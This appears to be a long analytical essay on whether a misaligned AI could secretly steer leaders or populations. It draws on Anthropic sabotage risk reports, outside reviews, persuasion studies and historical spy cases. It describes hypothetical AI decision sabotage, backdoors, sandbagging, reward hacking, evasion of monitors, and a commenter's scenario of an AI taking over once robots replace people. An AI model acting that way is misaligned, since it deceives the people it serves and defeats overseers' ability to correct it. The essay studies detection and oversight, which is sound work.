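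- Another pointed out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words.
- A third imagined a likeable AI bringing together talented people who would seek power on its behalf. But the people this commenter had seen declare their love for GPT-4o or Claude were mostly not the young engineers and security experts such a plan would need.

Another commenter asked what a persuasive AI could do with power if it still needed people to keep civilization running. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could replace people. This would require the AI to shape public opinion, but only until it no longer needed human cooperation.

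### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that the most convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI systems replace workers but earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, who can also decide which culture to pay for. Davidson doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would give up control if truthful AI advisers warned them what was happening. He also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

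Kulveit replied that legal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Money does not guarantee cultural influence either. Kulveit claimed, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in America, and even the views of Elon Musk, who is vastly richer than they are. A commenter objected that kings had not lost power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which makes the history look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

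In another reply, a defender of the paper argued that economic, cultural and political losses reinforce one another, and that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a century and then left everything to their AI. Davidson agreed that culture could shift toward handing over control even if people kept their wealth, but thought "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" described the danger better.

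Several of Davidson's reassurances no longer apply if a misaligned AI is influencing people deliberately. Leaders could not count on truthful AI advice, and the AI might sabotage attempts to respond. Another comment on his post raises a problem for the diffuse strategy. Suppose 99% of the AI systems producing content favor giving power to AI and 1% favor keeping it with people. If both groups can make about equally engaging content, people may prefer the content that takes their side, in which case producing far more of it would not be enough to win. This objection is strongest when people can see that there are two sides, and they may not recognize a slight slant in an answer about taxes as taking a side.

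Other critics question whether the drift would happen. Commenters on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggest building *corrigible* AI, which would act as an extension of its user and accept correction. One commenter notes that Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would solve the problem. In 2026, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questioned whether institutions serve people well enough today for Kulveit and colleagues' account of institutional decline to work. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions serve people only imperfectly, but their account still relies on people having enough influence to correct mistakes. If people already have less influence than the account assumes, some of the proposed remedies may not work either.

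Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that theories of gradual decline leave out organized resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that worsens the problem but not the feedback that could slow it. People interpret new technology, form movements and fight over how to use it, and their expectations about AI could cause serious conflict before the most powerful systems exist. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

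Jedlička's argument is stronger against drift that people can see, such as widespread job losses, than against a hidden slant. Workers who lose their jobs to AI know it and can organize in response, but people whose opinion of a bill has shifted slightly may not know that they have anything to resist.

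## The view that both strategies would be weak or caught

Some skeptics doubt that a misaligned AI would achieve much with either strategy. It would have to mislead leaders repeatedly to steer them, and it would probably slip up while people could still switch it off. Shifting a whole population would mean changing opinions that barely respond to persuasion and tend to drift back afterward.

No single work makes this whole case. The part about leaders comes mainly from an AI developer's assessments of its own models, and the part about populations comes from persuasion experiments and studies of election campaigns.

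### Anthropic's assessment of the risk to governments

The most detailed assessment of how a model might mislead a government is in the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. One part deals with *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report describes eight ways this could happen.

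One of them, *decision sabotage* in major governments, closely resembles the example of the minister's assistant. The model influences which information and ideas reach important decision-makers in order to push the government toward actions that give the model more power or otherwise serve its interests.

Anthropic rates each pathway by frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single act would be). It rates decision sabotage high on frequency and moderate on complexity. The model would have to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers, over many interactions, without becoming obvious. A plan aimed at very few people can therefore require many acts, each of which someone might notice.

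Rushing's AI adviser needs fewer lies, because it lies only when a lie matters. The expectation that frequent lies would be caught is therefore less reassuring against a plan like that.

Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way, and rates the strength of each.

The reason Anthropic rates as strong is that Opus 4.6 does not seem inclined to sabotage government decisions. Anthropic's tests found no consistent goals that would lead the model to do so. A plan that requires frequent acts in many settings would need a stable goal, not just an occasional lapse, and the tests should have revealed such a goal. Anthropic considers this largely sufficient to rule out the risk.

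The evidence specific to governments is thin, though. Anthropic ran only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether the model would behave differently when managing information for a government. It also assessed a version of Claude Gov, which it makes for US national security customers, but used only automated tests of its behavior. Anthropic justified this by saying that the version differs only slightly from a public model it had already examined more thoroughly.

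Anthropic makes an exception for backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only in certain circumstances. A backdoor could, for example, make a model secretly loyal to a foreign state. The company knew of no successful attack of this kind and thought one was unlikely to succeed. But it sees little of how governments use its models, so it has trouble designing realistic tests.

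Anthropic rates one reason, limited government use of AI, as moderate. Governments, and legislatures in particular, tend to adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models were not known to be highly reliable. Officials would therefore be unlikely to give a model enough responsibility to shape their views.

This reason may not hold for long, because Pentagon staff have taken up GenAI.mil quickly. Anthropic lists heavy government reliance on language models among the developments that would call its assessment into doubt. It would be enough to have credible evidence that any language model, even another company's, could heavily influence high-stakes decisions in a major government that uses Claude.

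The third reason is monitoring, which Anthropic rates as weak. It is much less able to monitor what its models do for outside customers than what they do for its own staff, and its automatic monitors do not cover outside use. It still thinks officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage, either in the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or because the model's recommendations were clumsy or inexplicable. That assumes the model would be bad at steering people, but the minister's slanted briefing was neither clumsy nor inexplicable.

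Anthropic's reassurance about governments therefore depends mostly on the model's motives and only slightly on anyone catching it. This is a sensible way to assess Opus 4.6, but it would be little help in assessing a model that did want influence, because the strongest of the three reasons would no longer apply.

Anthropic also believes that governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers. It ranks developers first because they tend to give models the most powerful forms of access earliest, and because sabotage there could do the most to change the future course of AI. This ranking is compatible with Anthropic's low estimate of the danger, since governments have a large share of a total it considers very small.

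None of the eight pathways involves shifting the opinions of the general public. Anthropic claims only that these eight, together with others that have similar causes and remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. Anthropic may consider mass influence less dangerous, or may have left it out because it does not fit an assessment focused on sabotage inside organizations.

In two of the other pathways, a model undermines Anthropic's own safety research, either by doing slightly worse work on thousands of tasks or by tampering with a few important experiments. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection against the first and moderate protection against the second. This supports the common argument's claim that small, scattered acts are harder to detect. But monitoring is also weak against decision sabotage, which targets only a few people, because Anthropic can't see most of what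 happens inside a government.

### How the assessment changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic (2025) had tried out this kind of assessment in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which dealt mainly with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. The report was strongly reassuring about harm that would require a long, reliable and well-hidden plan, but less so about harm that a single act could cause.

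This was partly because Opus 4 made many mistakes. It often went wrong on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes failed at two-digit arithmetic, and it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. It was also bad at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers gave it an ordinary job and a harmful one that it had to hide. When Opus 4 could think in writing before it acted, it could not avoid mentioning the hidden job. Anthropic cautioned that better prompting might have improved its performance.

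Applied to leaders, these findings are more reassuring about elaborate schemes, like the month-long plot against the politician's adviser, than about one misleading paragraph on the morning of a close vote. That paragraph would work best if the leader already trusted the assistant, but an assistant can earn trust by being useful, without having planned anything.

Reassurance that depends on a model's incompetence does not last, because models keep improving. In February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Two months later, it put the length of such tasks at "hours or days" for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

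METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also questioned the evidence about motives. In its review of the sabotage assessment for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment. Models can sometimes tell they are being tested and may behave better as a result. METR had also noticed some minor misbehavior that the tests missed, which suggested there might be more.

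In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It did not consider harm from outside use, which would include use by governments, because only a small set of customers had access. The assessment covered a more patient model that decides it must not be caught, and so might do nothing or act only in ways that nobody would notice for many months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models because it expected to see some failed attempts first.

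The April assessment also reports a test of the system that monitors models during training. Anthropic gave this system examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing its task properly, and the system detected about 90% of them. The tricks it did not reliably detect included a very simple one, in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer, a mistake that a busy official could also make.

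The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the clearest version of the argument that a misaligned AI would be caught. It has four steps:

1. A model that wanted to cause serious harm would probably have to try several times.
2. Many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic's monitors could see them.
3. The monitors would probably detect at least one.
4. Anthropic would then be likely to prevent serious harm.

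This argument works even with poor monitors, since they will probably catch something if they get enough independent chances. But Anthropic applies it only to reversible harm from models used inside the company, and excludes the case of a model doing slightly worse work on many tasks. For outside use, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely than from internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to be prevented if a model attempts it. The strongest argument therefore doesn't cover the minister's assistant, and the law she passes may not be reversible.

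| Assessment | Main models | Overall rating | Treatment of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | A separate pathway |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | A separate pathway, second only to AI developers |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Left out |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | A separate pathway, with less confidence about prevention than for most internal use |

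The August rating was the first to drop the word "very". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it had become less certain of them and so raised the rating.

### What the critics replied

Critics of the claim that Anthropic would notice could simply point to the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had run cybersecurity tests in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three cases they broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic discovered this only when similar trouble at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

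Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the number slightly more weakly, as roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude *could* have obtained access. But the rest of the account supports Mowshowitz. The first search missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic examined them in August, it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

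Nobody noticed the January break-in for about seven months, even though it involved a real computer system and left traces such as web addresses. A slightly slanted briefing leaves nothing as easy to search for. But Anthropic had kept its records, and once it knew what to look for, it could check hundreds of millions of them. A government that kept its assistant's briefings could do something similar, but it would first need a reason to look.

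The incidents are better evidence about monitoring than about the models' motives. An outside company had misconfigured the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A system that was trying to hide might have been even harder to detect.

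Mowshowitz also objects that, even if the monitors work, detecting a dangerous attempt once might not prompt anyone to act. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehavior from its models, and a dangerous attempt might look much the same. An official who found that an assistant had left an important fact out of a summary would probably correct the summary and carry on, because AI systems often leave things out by accident.

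He also noticed that Anthropic's monitoring concentrates on steps where a model uses a tool, for example to run code. He inferred that it would probably miss steps where the model was only trying to persuade the user. That focus makes sense if the main worry is damage to computer systems, but detecting influence over people would require checking the conversation itself.

Mowshowitz agreed that near-term catastrophic harm was unlikely and that current models were probably not very good at acting in secret. But he had expected better arguments, and finished the assessment slightly more worried than he began. He was inclined to call the risk "medium".

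METR's view was closer to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared other material as well as its drafts.

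Anthropic has since conceded part of the critics' case. In documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before a planned share sale, it told investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehavior, IBTimes UK reported. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so this does not mean that Anthropic expects to miss something serious. But steering a leader or a population would involve subtle and diffuse misbehavior.

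### How far AI changes people's minds in experiments

Even on the skeptical view about populations, AI systems clearly can change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) is the study of about 77,000 people that Gausen described. Its participants, all adults in Britain, discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The study covered 707 issues, so the results do not depend on a few unusual topics.

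Talking to a model was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective methods, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by about 26. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

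A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift, which is a lot for a conversation that typically lasted less than ten minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI systems can persuade people better than expert human persuaders can. It is therefore hard to argue that AI is too unpersuasive to matter.

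How the models persuaded people gives the skeptics more support. The models relied mainly on giving people a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims that researchers could check were inaccurate. A chatbot trying to slant its answers unnoticed could not put twenty political claims, many of them false, into a reply about tax forms, so it would have to give up much of what made the models in the experiment effective.

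How much a slant could achieve over time depends on whether its effect keeps fading after the first month. Suppose that one conversation a month moves someone 2 points, and that 40% of each shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, the person has moved only about 3.3 points right after the twelfth conversation. If the remaining 40% is permanent, they have moved almost 11. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish between these possibilities. The calculation also assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which may overstate the chatbot's effect.

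### Why real campaigns achieve less

Real attempts to change votes have been much less successful than these experiments might suggest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate was that these methods had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Campaigns sometimes changed minds by contacting people long before the election, but the effects faded before people voted.

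Foreign influence campaigns are a closer comparison because they are hidden. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, studied accounts that people working for Russia had disguised as those of ordinary Americans. They surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and worked out which posts from these accounts could have appeared in each person's feed.

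Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and that most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

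The operation was secret and reached millions of people, but its messages were a small number among very many others, and most of them went to people who already agreed. This is good evidence that wide reach is not enough, but weaker evidence against very small effects. If a campaign changed the mind of one person in a thousand, a survey of 1,500 people would include only one or two of them, and no statistical method could distinguish them from people who had changed their minds for other reasons. The diffuse strategy requires only shifts of about this size.

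### From a paid conversation to daily life

Participants in an experiment are paid to discuss politics, but in daily life few people choose to spend ten minutes with someone who is trying to change their vote. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuading people from getting their attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, a modest advantage over the roughly $100 for traditional campaigning. They thought traditional methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

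A misaligned AI that is already a popular assistant would not have to buy attention, because people come to it with their own questions. This is the main reason evidence from campaigns may understate what such a system could do. But people would still have to ask about the relevant issue. Suppose a slanted conversation moves someone by 5 points, 40% of that shift remains after a month, and one user in 20 asks about the issue. The average shift across all users after a month is then 0.1 points, a fiftieth of the initial effect of a single conversation.

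People also hear other views in daily life. A participant in an experiment talks to one model and rates their agreement immediately afterward, before hearing any objections, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bill at home may hear the opposite case on the radio that evening. Rushing's argument about shared sources suggests that this protection would be weaker if the presenter had used the same chatbot to prepare the program.

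How much chatbots can persuade people also depends on the subject. Voters in a general election usually know which party they prefer, which helps explain why campaigns find it hard to change their choice. People had weaker opinions on many of the issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Chatbots may therefore have most influence on obscure questions, such as how a regulator should test AI models. Few voters choose a candidate based on such questions, so a large change in opinion might have little effect on policy. The change would matter more if the government held a public consultation or a referendum on the question.

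Finally, someone who moves from 40 to 45 on an agreement scale still disagrees with the statement and may vote and act exactly as before. Experiments can show that a conversation changes what people say they believe, but they provide much less evidence about what people then do.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ over how long scrutiny takes to work. Skeptics expect that an AI steering leaders would make a revealing mistake fairly early. Rushing predicts that it would build up a record of good advice that makes later mistakes easier to excuse. Anthropic took seven months to find the January break-in, which shows that even a careful organization can be slow, but one case can't establish how slow organizations usually are.

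Anthropic's assessments also assume that officials would notice the steering itself because they would recognize clumsy advice. Critics reply that good steering would look like ordinary advice. When the target is a whole population, a shift too small to appear in a survey may also be too small to change anything.

The two sides disagree about what would happen after discovery. Anthropic assumes that a handful of clear cases would lead it to restrict or retrain the model, but in one ending of *AI 2027*, leaders keep using the system after their own staff have caught it. Those who worry about mass influence add that correcting a chatbot does not change the minds of people who already believed it.

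The remaining disagreement is over how patient the AI would be. An AI that wants results before its developer replaces it has to act often or boldly, so monitors get more chances to catch it. An AI that can wait may misbehave so rarely that it looks trustworthy for years. Anthropic considers such patience unlikely in the models it has studied most closely, mainly because it would expect less patient failures to come first.

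## How long hidden influence over leaders has lasted

If the common argument is right, rivals, officials and journalists will soon catch anyone who secretly steers a leader. History is a partial test of this, because some people have worked close to leaders for years while hiding whom they served or how much influence they had.

A secretary who copies a chancellor's letters for a foreign state has access, but she has influence only if the chancellor does something differently because of her. Intelligence services mostly want secrets, so a long career as a spy does not show that anyone could steer a government for that long.

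### Günter Guillaume and Willy Brandt

Günter Guillaume began working in West Germany in 1956 as an agent of the Stasi, East Germany's secret service. He joined the Social Democratic Party the next year and rose through it. By 1972 he was a personal assistant to Willy Brandt, the party's chairman and West Germany's chancellor.

Around 1973, the West German security services received information that Guillaume was a spy and asked Brandt to carry on as usual. Brandt agreed, and took a private vacation with Guillaume. Police arrested Guillaume on 24 April 1974, and Brandt resigned as chancellor twelve days later. A court sentenced Guillaume to 13 years in prison, but he returned to East Germany in 1981.

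Günter Guillaume and his wife passed information about NATO and the Social Democrats to the Stasi. This shows that they had access, but not that Guillaume changed any of Chancellor Willy Brandt's decisions. His exposure had a clearer effect on West German politics than his spying did, because it helped bring down Brandt. The security services let Guillaume keep his access for months after they began to suspect him, to avoid alerting him. An adviser who was influencing Brandt's decisions could also have used those months to keep doing so.

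### Choi Soon-sil and Park Geun-hye

Choi Soon-sil was a businesswoman with no official position in the South Korean government. Her father had led a cult-like religious group, and her husband had been chief of staff to Park Geun-hye when Park was a lawmaker. Park became president in February 2013. She and Choi had been connected for years, so the secret was mainly how deeply Choi was involved in her work as president.

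On 24 October 2016, the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had obtained a tablet, apparently Choi's, that allegedly contained drafts of presidential speeches. The next day, Park admitted to a private relationship with Choi and apologized. Within a week, thousands were protesting in Seoul. The National Assembly impeached Park on 9 December by 234 votes to 56, and all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove her on 10 March 2017. Choi's role had stayed largely hidden for more than three and a half years of Park's presidency, and Park lost office four and a half months after the broadcast.

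The evidence of influence is stronger here than in Guillaume's case, because courts convicted Choi of abuse of power, bribery and interfering in government business, and sentenced her to 20 years in prison. The drafts on a tablet show only that she could read them. It is still unclear how much of Park's policy came from Choi.

Choi also resembles a trusted AI adviser more than a spy does, because the president knew about her and wanted her help. A leader embarrassed about relying on someone may help hide it. Asking questions can also be risky. When a Japanese newspaper's Seoul bureau chief wrote in 2014 about Park and the former husband of Choi, prosecutors accused him of defaming the president.

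### Ana Montes and American policy on Cuba

Ana Montes was far less prominent than Brandt's assistant or Park's friend, and she lasted much longer. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) describes her career in detail. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the US Department of Justice and angry about American policy in Central America. In 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the Pentagon. She worked there as an analyst for 16 years, until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

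Her employers had several chances to catch her. She passed a polygraph test, and in April 1996 a colleague reported her. Two months earlier, Cuba had shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before the shootdown, Montes had arranged for government staff to meet members of a think tank who had just visited Cuba. Soon after the shootdown, someone from the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned all this to influence American public opinion, and that Montes had helped.

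A DIA investigator interviewed Montes that November and checked her answers with other people who knew about the meeting. He could not confirm the allegation. She kept her security clearance, gained access to another secret program the following May, and went on spying for almost five years after the interview. Around the same time, she received one of the highest awards in American intelligence.

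By 1998, several agencies were searching for a Cuban agent whose name they didn't know. An early theory was that the agent worked at the CIA. Investigators tried to find out who had traveled to the American base at Guantanamo, but officials had routinely destroyed some of the records after six months, and the search produced no leads. The head of the FBI's Cuba unit described the investigation to a colleague, Robert Hanssen, who had started spying for Moscow more than 20 years earlier, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported.

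By November 2000, the DIA was briefing Pentagon leaders about Montes, but she stayed in her job for ten more months while the FBI gathered evidence. One counterintelligence official later told the inspector general's staff that she was caught only "because we got lucky". She pleaded guilty in 2002, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023.

Montes was well placed to influence policy because leaders rely on analysts to judge how dangerous other countries are. According to the Miami Herald, she played down the danger from Cuba in a 1998 Pentagon report to Congress, which called Cuba "a negligible threat". But she did not control the report. Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote in a letter (Department of Defense, 1998) that the DIA had coordinated it with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, among others. Any of these agencies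 could have objected, but they could also have deferred to Montes. Many defense officials regarded her as "Ms. Cuba", although analysts elsewhere thought less of her.

The report's conclusion may also have been correct. Cohen agreed that the conventional military threat had decreased, but according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary Cohen Forwards Cuban Threat Assessment to Congress* (1998), he said he was still concerned about Cuban spying against the United States. By then, Montes had been working for Cuba inside his department for 13 years.

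To measure her influence, someone would have to work out what the agencies would have written without her. The official damage assessment, published more than three years after her arrest, concentrated instead on the secrets she had put at risk.

| Person | Access before exposure | How it came to light | Evidence of influence on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume | About two years as Brandt's personal assistant, after 16 years undercover | Information received by the security services | None that is clear |
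| Choi | More than three and a half years of Park's presidency | A tablet computer obtained by journalists | Convictions for abuse of power and interfering in government business |
| Montes | 16 years as a DIA analyst | A search for an unknown agent, helped by luck | Disputed, mainly over one report to Congress |

The least famous of the three had access the longest. This fits the idea that obscure officials attract less scrutiny than people who stand next to a leader, though three cases cannot establish it. None of the three lost their position because the leader noticed bad advice. Montes's colleague came closest to noticing an attempt at steering, but the investigator could not confirm it. These cases are a reason to doubt Anthropic's expectation that officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage by an AI.

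### How long known spies have lasted

These three cases are famous because they caused scandals, so they may not be typical even of people who were exposed. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses since 1947 and groups them by when they began.

| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
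|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

About 27% of the 209 spies (56) lasted at least five years, and a quarter never passed on anything. Many of the failures in the 1980s were young members of the armed forces who volunteered to spy for money and were bad at it.

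Part of the fall in long careers, which Herbig calls a "heartening finding for counterespionage", comes from counting people who never passed any information. Among those who did pass some, the share who lasted five years or more was 40% in the first group, 42% in the second and 25% in the third. The first drop in the table reflects more failed attempts, because successful spies in the 1980s lasted about as long as their predecessors.

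The second drop may be partly an illusion, because the most recent spies have had less time to build long careers. Suppose four people start spying every year, and the authorities always catch two of them after one year and the other two after ten. Among those who started between 1947 and 1979, half of the known cases would be long ones. Among those who started between 1990 and 2015, only about 39% of the cases known by the end of 2015 would be long ones, because the authorities would not yet have caught the long-term spies who started after 2005. Detection would seem to have improved even though the authorities were catching spies no faster than before.

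A bigger problem is that no dataset can include spies whom nobody has found. Taylor and Snow (2010) acknowledge that their own collection of American cases leaves out undetected traitors. If 20 more Americans had spied undetected, the authorities would have caught about 91% of the total. If 209 more had, the authorities would have caught half. Herbig's figures would be the same either way, so they cannot show what share of spies gets caught. Undiscovered spies may also have lasted longer than the known ones, since spies who hide well are more likely to be missing from the data.

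Some known spies nearly escaped detection. Gabriele Gast, a political analyst, joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1973, after a background check failed to reveal that she had been working with the Stasi since 1968. She kept her secret until a defector exposed her in 1990, the year East Germany ceased to exist. If the East German government had stayed in power, she might have retired without anyone finding out.

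These figures still contradict the claim that people always notice hidden access quickly. But they are much weaker evidence about hidden influence, because most of the 209 passed on secrets. Stealing documents may be easier to conceal than steering a policy, since a leader's decisions are often public. Or it may be harder, because a thief has to move the documents and meet someone to hand them over.

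### What people have learned about politicians and chatbots

People have learned about politicians' use of chatbots much faster than they learned about these spies, often because the politicians talked about it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in an interview that he used ChatGPT, and the magazine *New Scientist* requested the records under freedom-of-information law. Eastern Eye described him as the first politician whose ChatGPT use had been revealed through such a request.

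The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion meant, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. The only question directly about policy was why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including cost, a lack of skills and a lack of government support, and suggested remedies such as government subsidies and collaborations with technology companies.

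These remedies would benefit companies that sell AI, but Kyle had asked why adoption was slow, and a human consultant might well have suggested the same things. One answer isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT leaned toward subsidies, and the records don't show whether Kyle acted on the advice.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had refused a broader request because separating official business from everything else would have cost too much, and suggested a narrower one. It turned down a later request as a "grossly oppressive burden", since officials would have had to search a large volume of material for anything exempt from release. The department therefore had records that outsiders could not see.

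Other parts of the government said they had no records to release. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that thousands of British civil servants were using an internal chatbot called Redbox, but departments said they did not keep the prompts. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm, found this surprising and thought keeping such records could be very important, even though courts had not required public bodies to do so.

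Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in 2025 that he regularly consulted AI tools, including ChatGPT, for "another opinion". UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reported that this drew criticism, and that his spokesperson replied that he did not share sensitive information with the tools. The reply did not address what the tools told him, which is where any steering would occur.

In later cases, such as the South Korean president's use of Gemini and the Downing Street aide's use of ChatGPT, people also argued mostly about whether anyone should have consulted a chatbot, rather than about whether its answers were slanted.

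### How an AI adviser differs from a human agent

Investigators often catch human agents by following money, travel or contacts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, reportedly received $2.5 million, and Hanssen received $600,000. Montes left much less of a financial trail because she spied out of conviction. According to Kilroy, a former US Army intelligence officer, the only payments she is known to have received covered her student debt and some equipment. But she still had to travel to Cuba and meet her handlers in secret.

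A misaligned AI would not need to do any of this. If its aims came from a fault in its training, it would have no paymaster. A foreign state that had tampered with its training would have left traces at the developer, but might never need to contact the model again. The security officers who watch a minister's human staff would have little to find.

On the other hand, an AI adviser can leave a much more complete record of its advice than a human adviser can. A department could save every briefing together with the papers the assistant had read, and an auditor could then look for facts that the assistant regularly left out. No such record exists of what Montes told colleagues in meetings. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reviewed more than 250,000 pages about her and still could not be certain it had everything it needed. But this only helps if the department keeps the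 records, and Redbox shows that governments don't always do so.

Officials can also question an AI in ways they can't question a person. Montes's plea deal required her to cooperate truthfully, and interviewers debriefed her many times. She insisted that the Cubans had not told her to apply to the DIA, although her lawyer had told prosecutors that they had. Interviewers could not erase her memory and ask again, but officials can give fresh copies of an AI the same papers a thousand times and compare the briefings.

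A small slant is easier to detect over many briefings. Suppose a fair assistant would mention recent accidents on the first page of half its briefings, and a slanted one does so in 40%. Over 20 briefings, the expected counts are ten and eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 1,000, they are 500 and 400, which is very unlikely to be chance. Officials would still have to decide what a fair briefing looks like, perhaps by asking other models and human experts to summarize the same papers.

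Repeated questioning has limits. A model may behave better if it recognizes a test, and a slant that appears only in one minister's office may depend on instructions or memories that the test copies lack. Even a consistent slant could come from biased training text rather than a hidden aim. But a department can stop using the assistant as soon as it has serious doubts, without the kind of proof that the FBI spent ten months collecting against Montes. It can then continue the investigation with a saved copy. If nobody has saved one and the developer has replaced the model, officials will have only the old briefings to examine.

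## Whether steering is noticed, in one conversation and across millions

Ana Montes's colleagues had 16 years to notice what she was doing. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy, or how to make up with a friend, may talk to it for ten minutes with nobody else watching. The common argument assumes that steering in such conversations is hard to notice. Researchers have tested part of this assumption by giving people an assistant with a hidden aim and checking whether they suspected anything.

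### What people notice during a conversation

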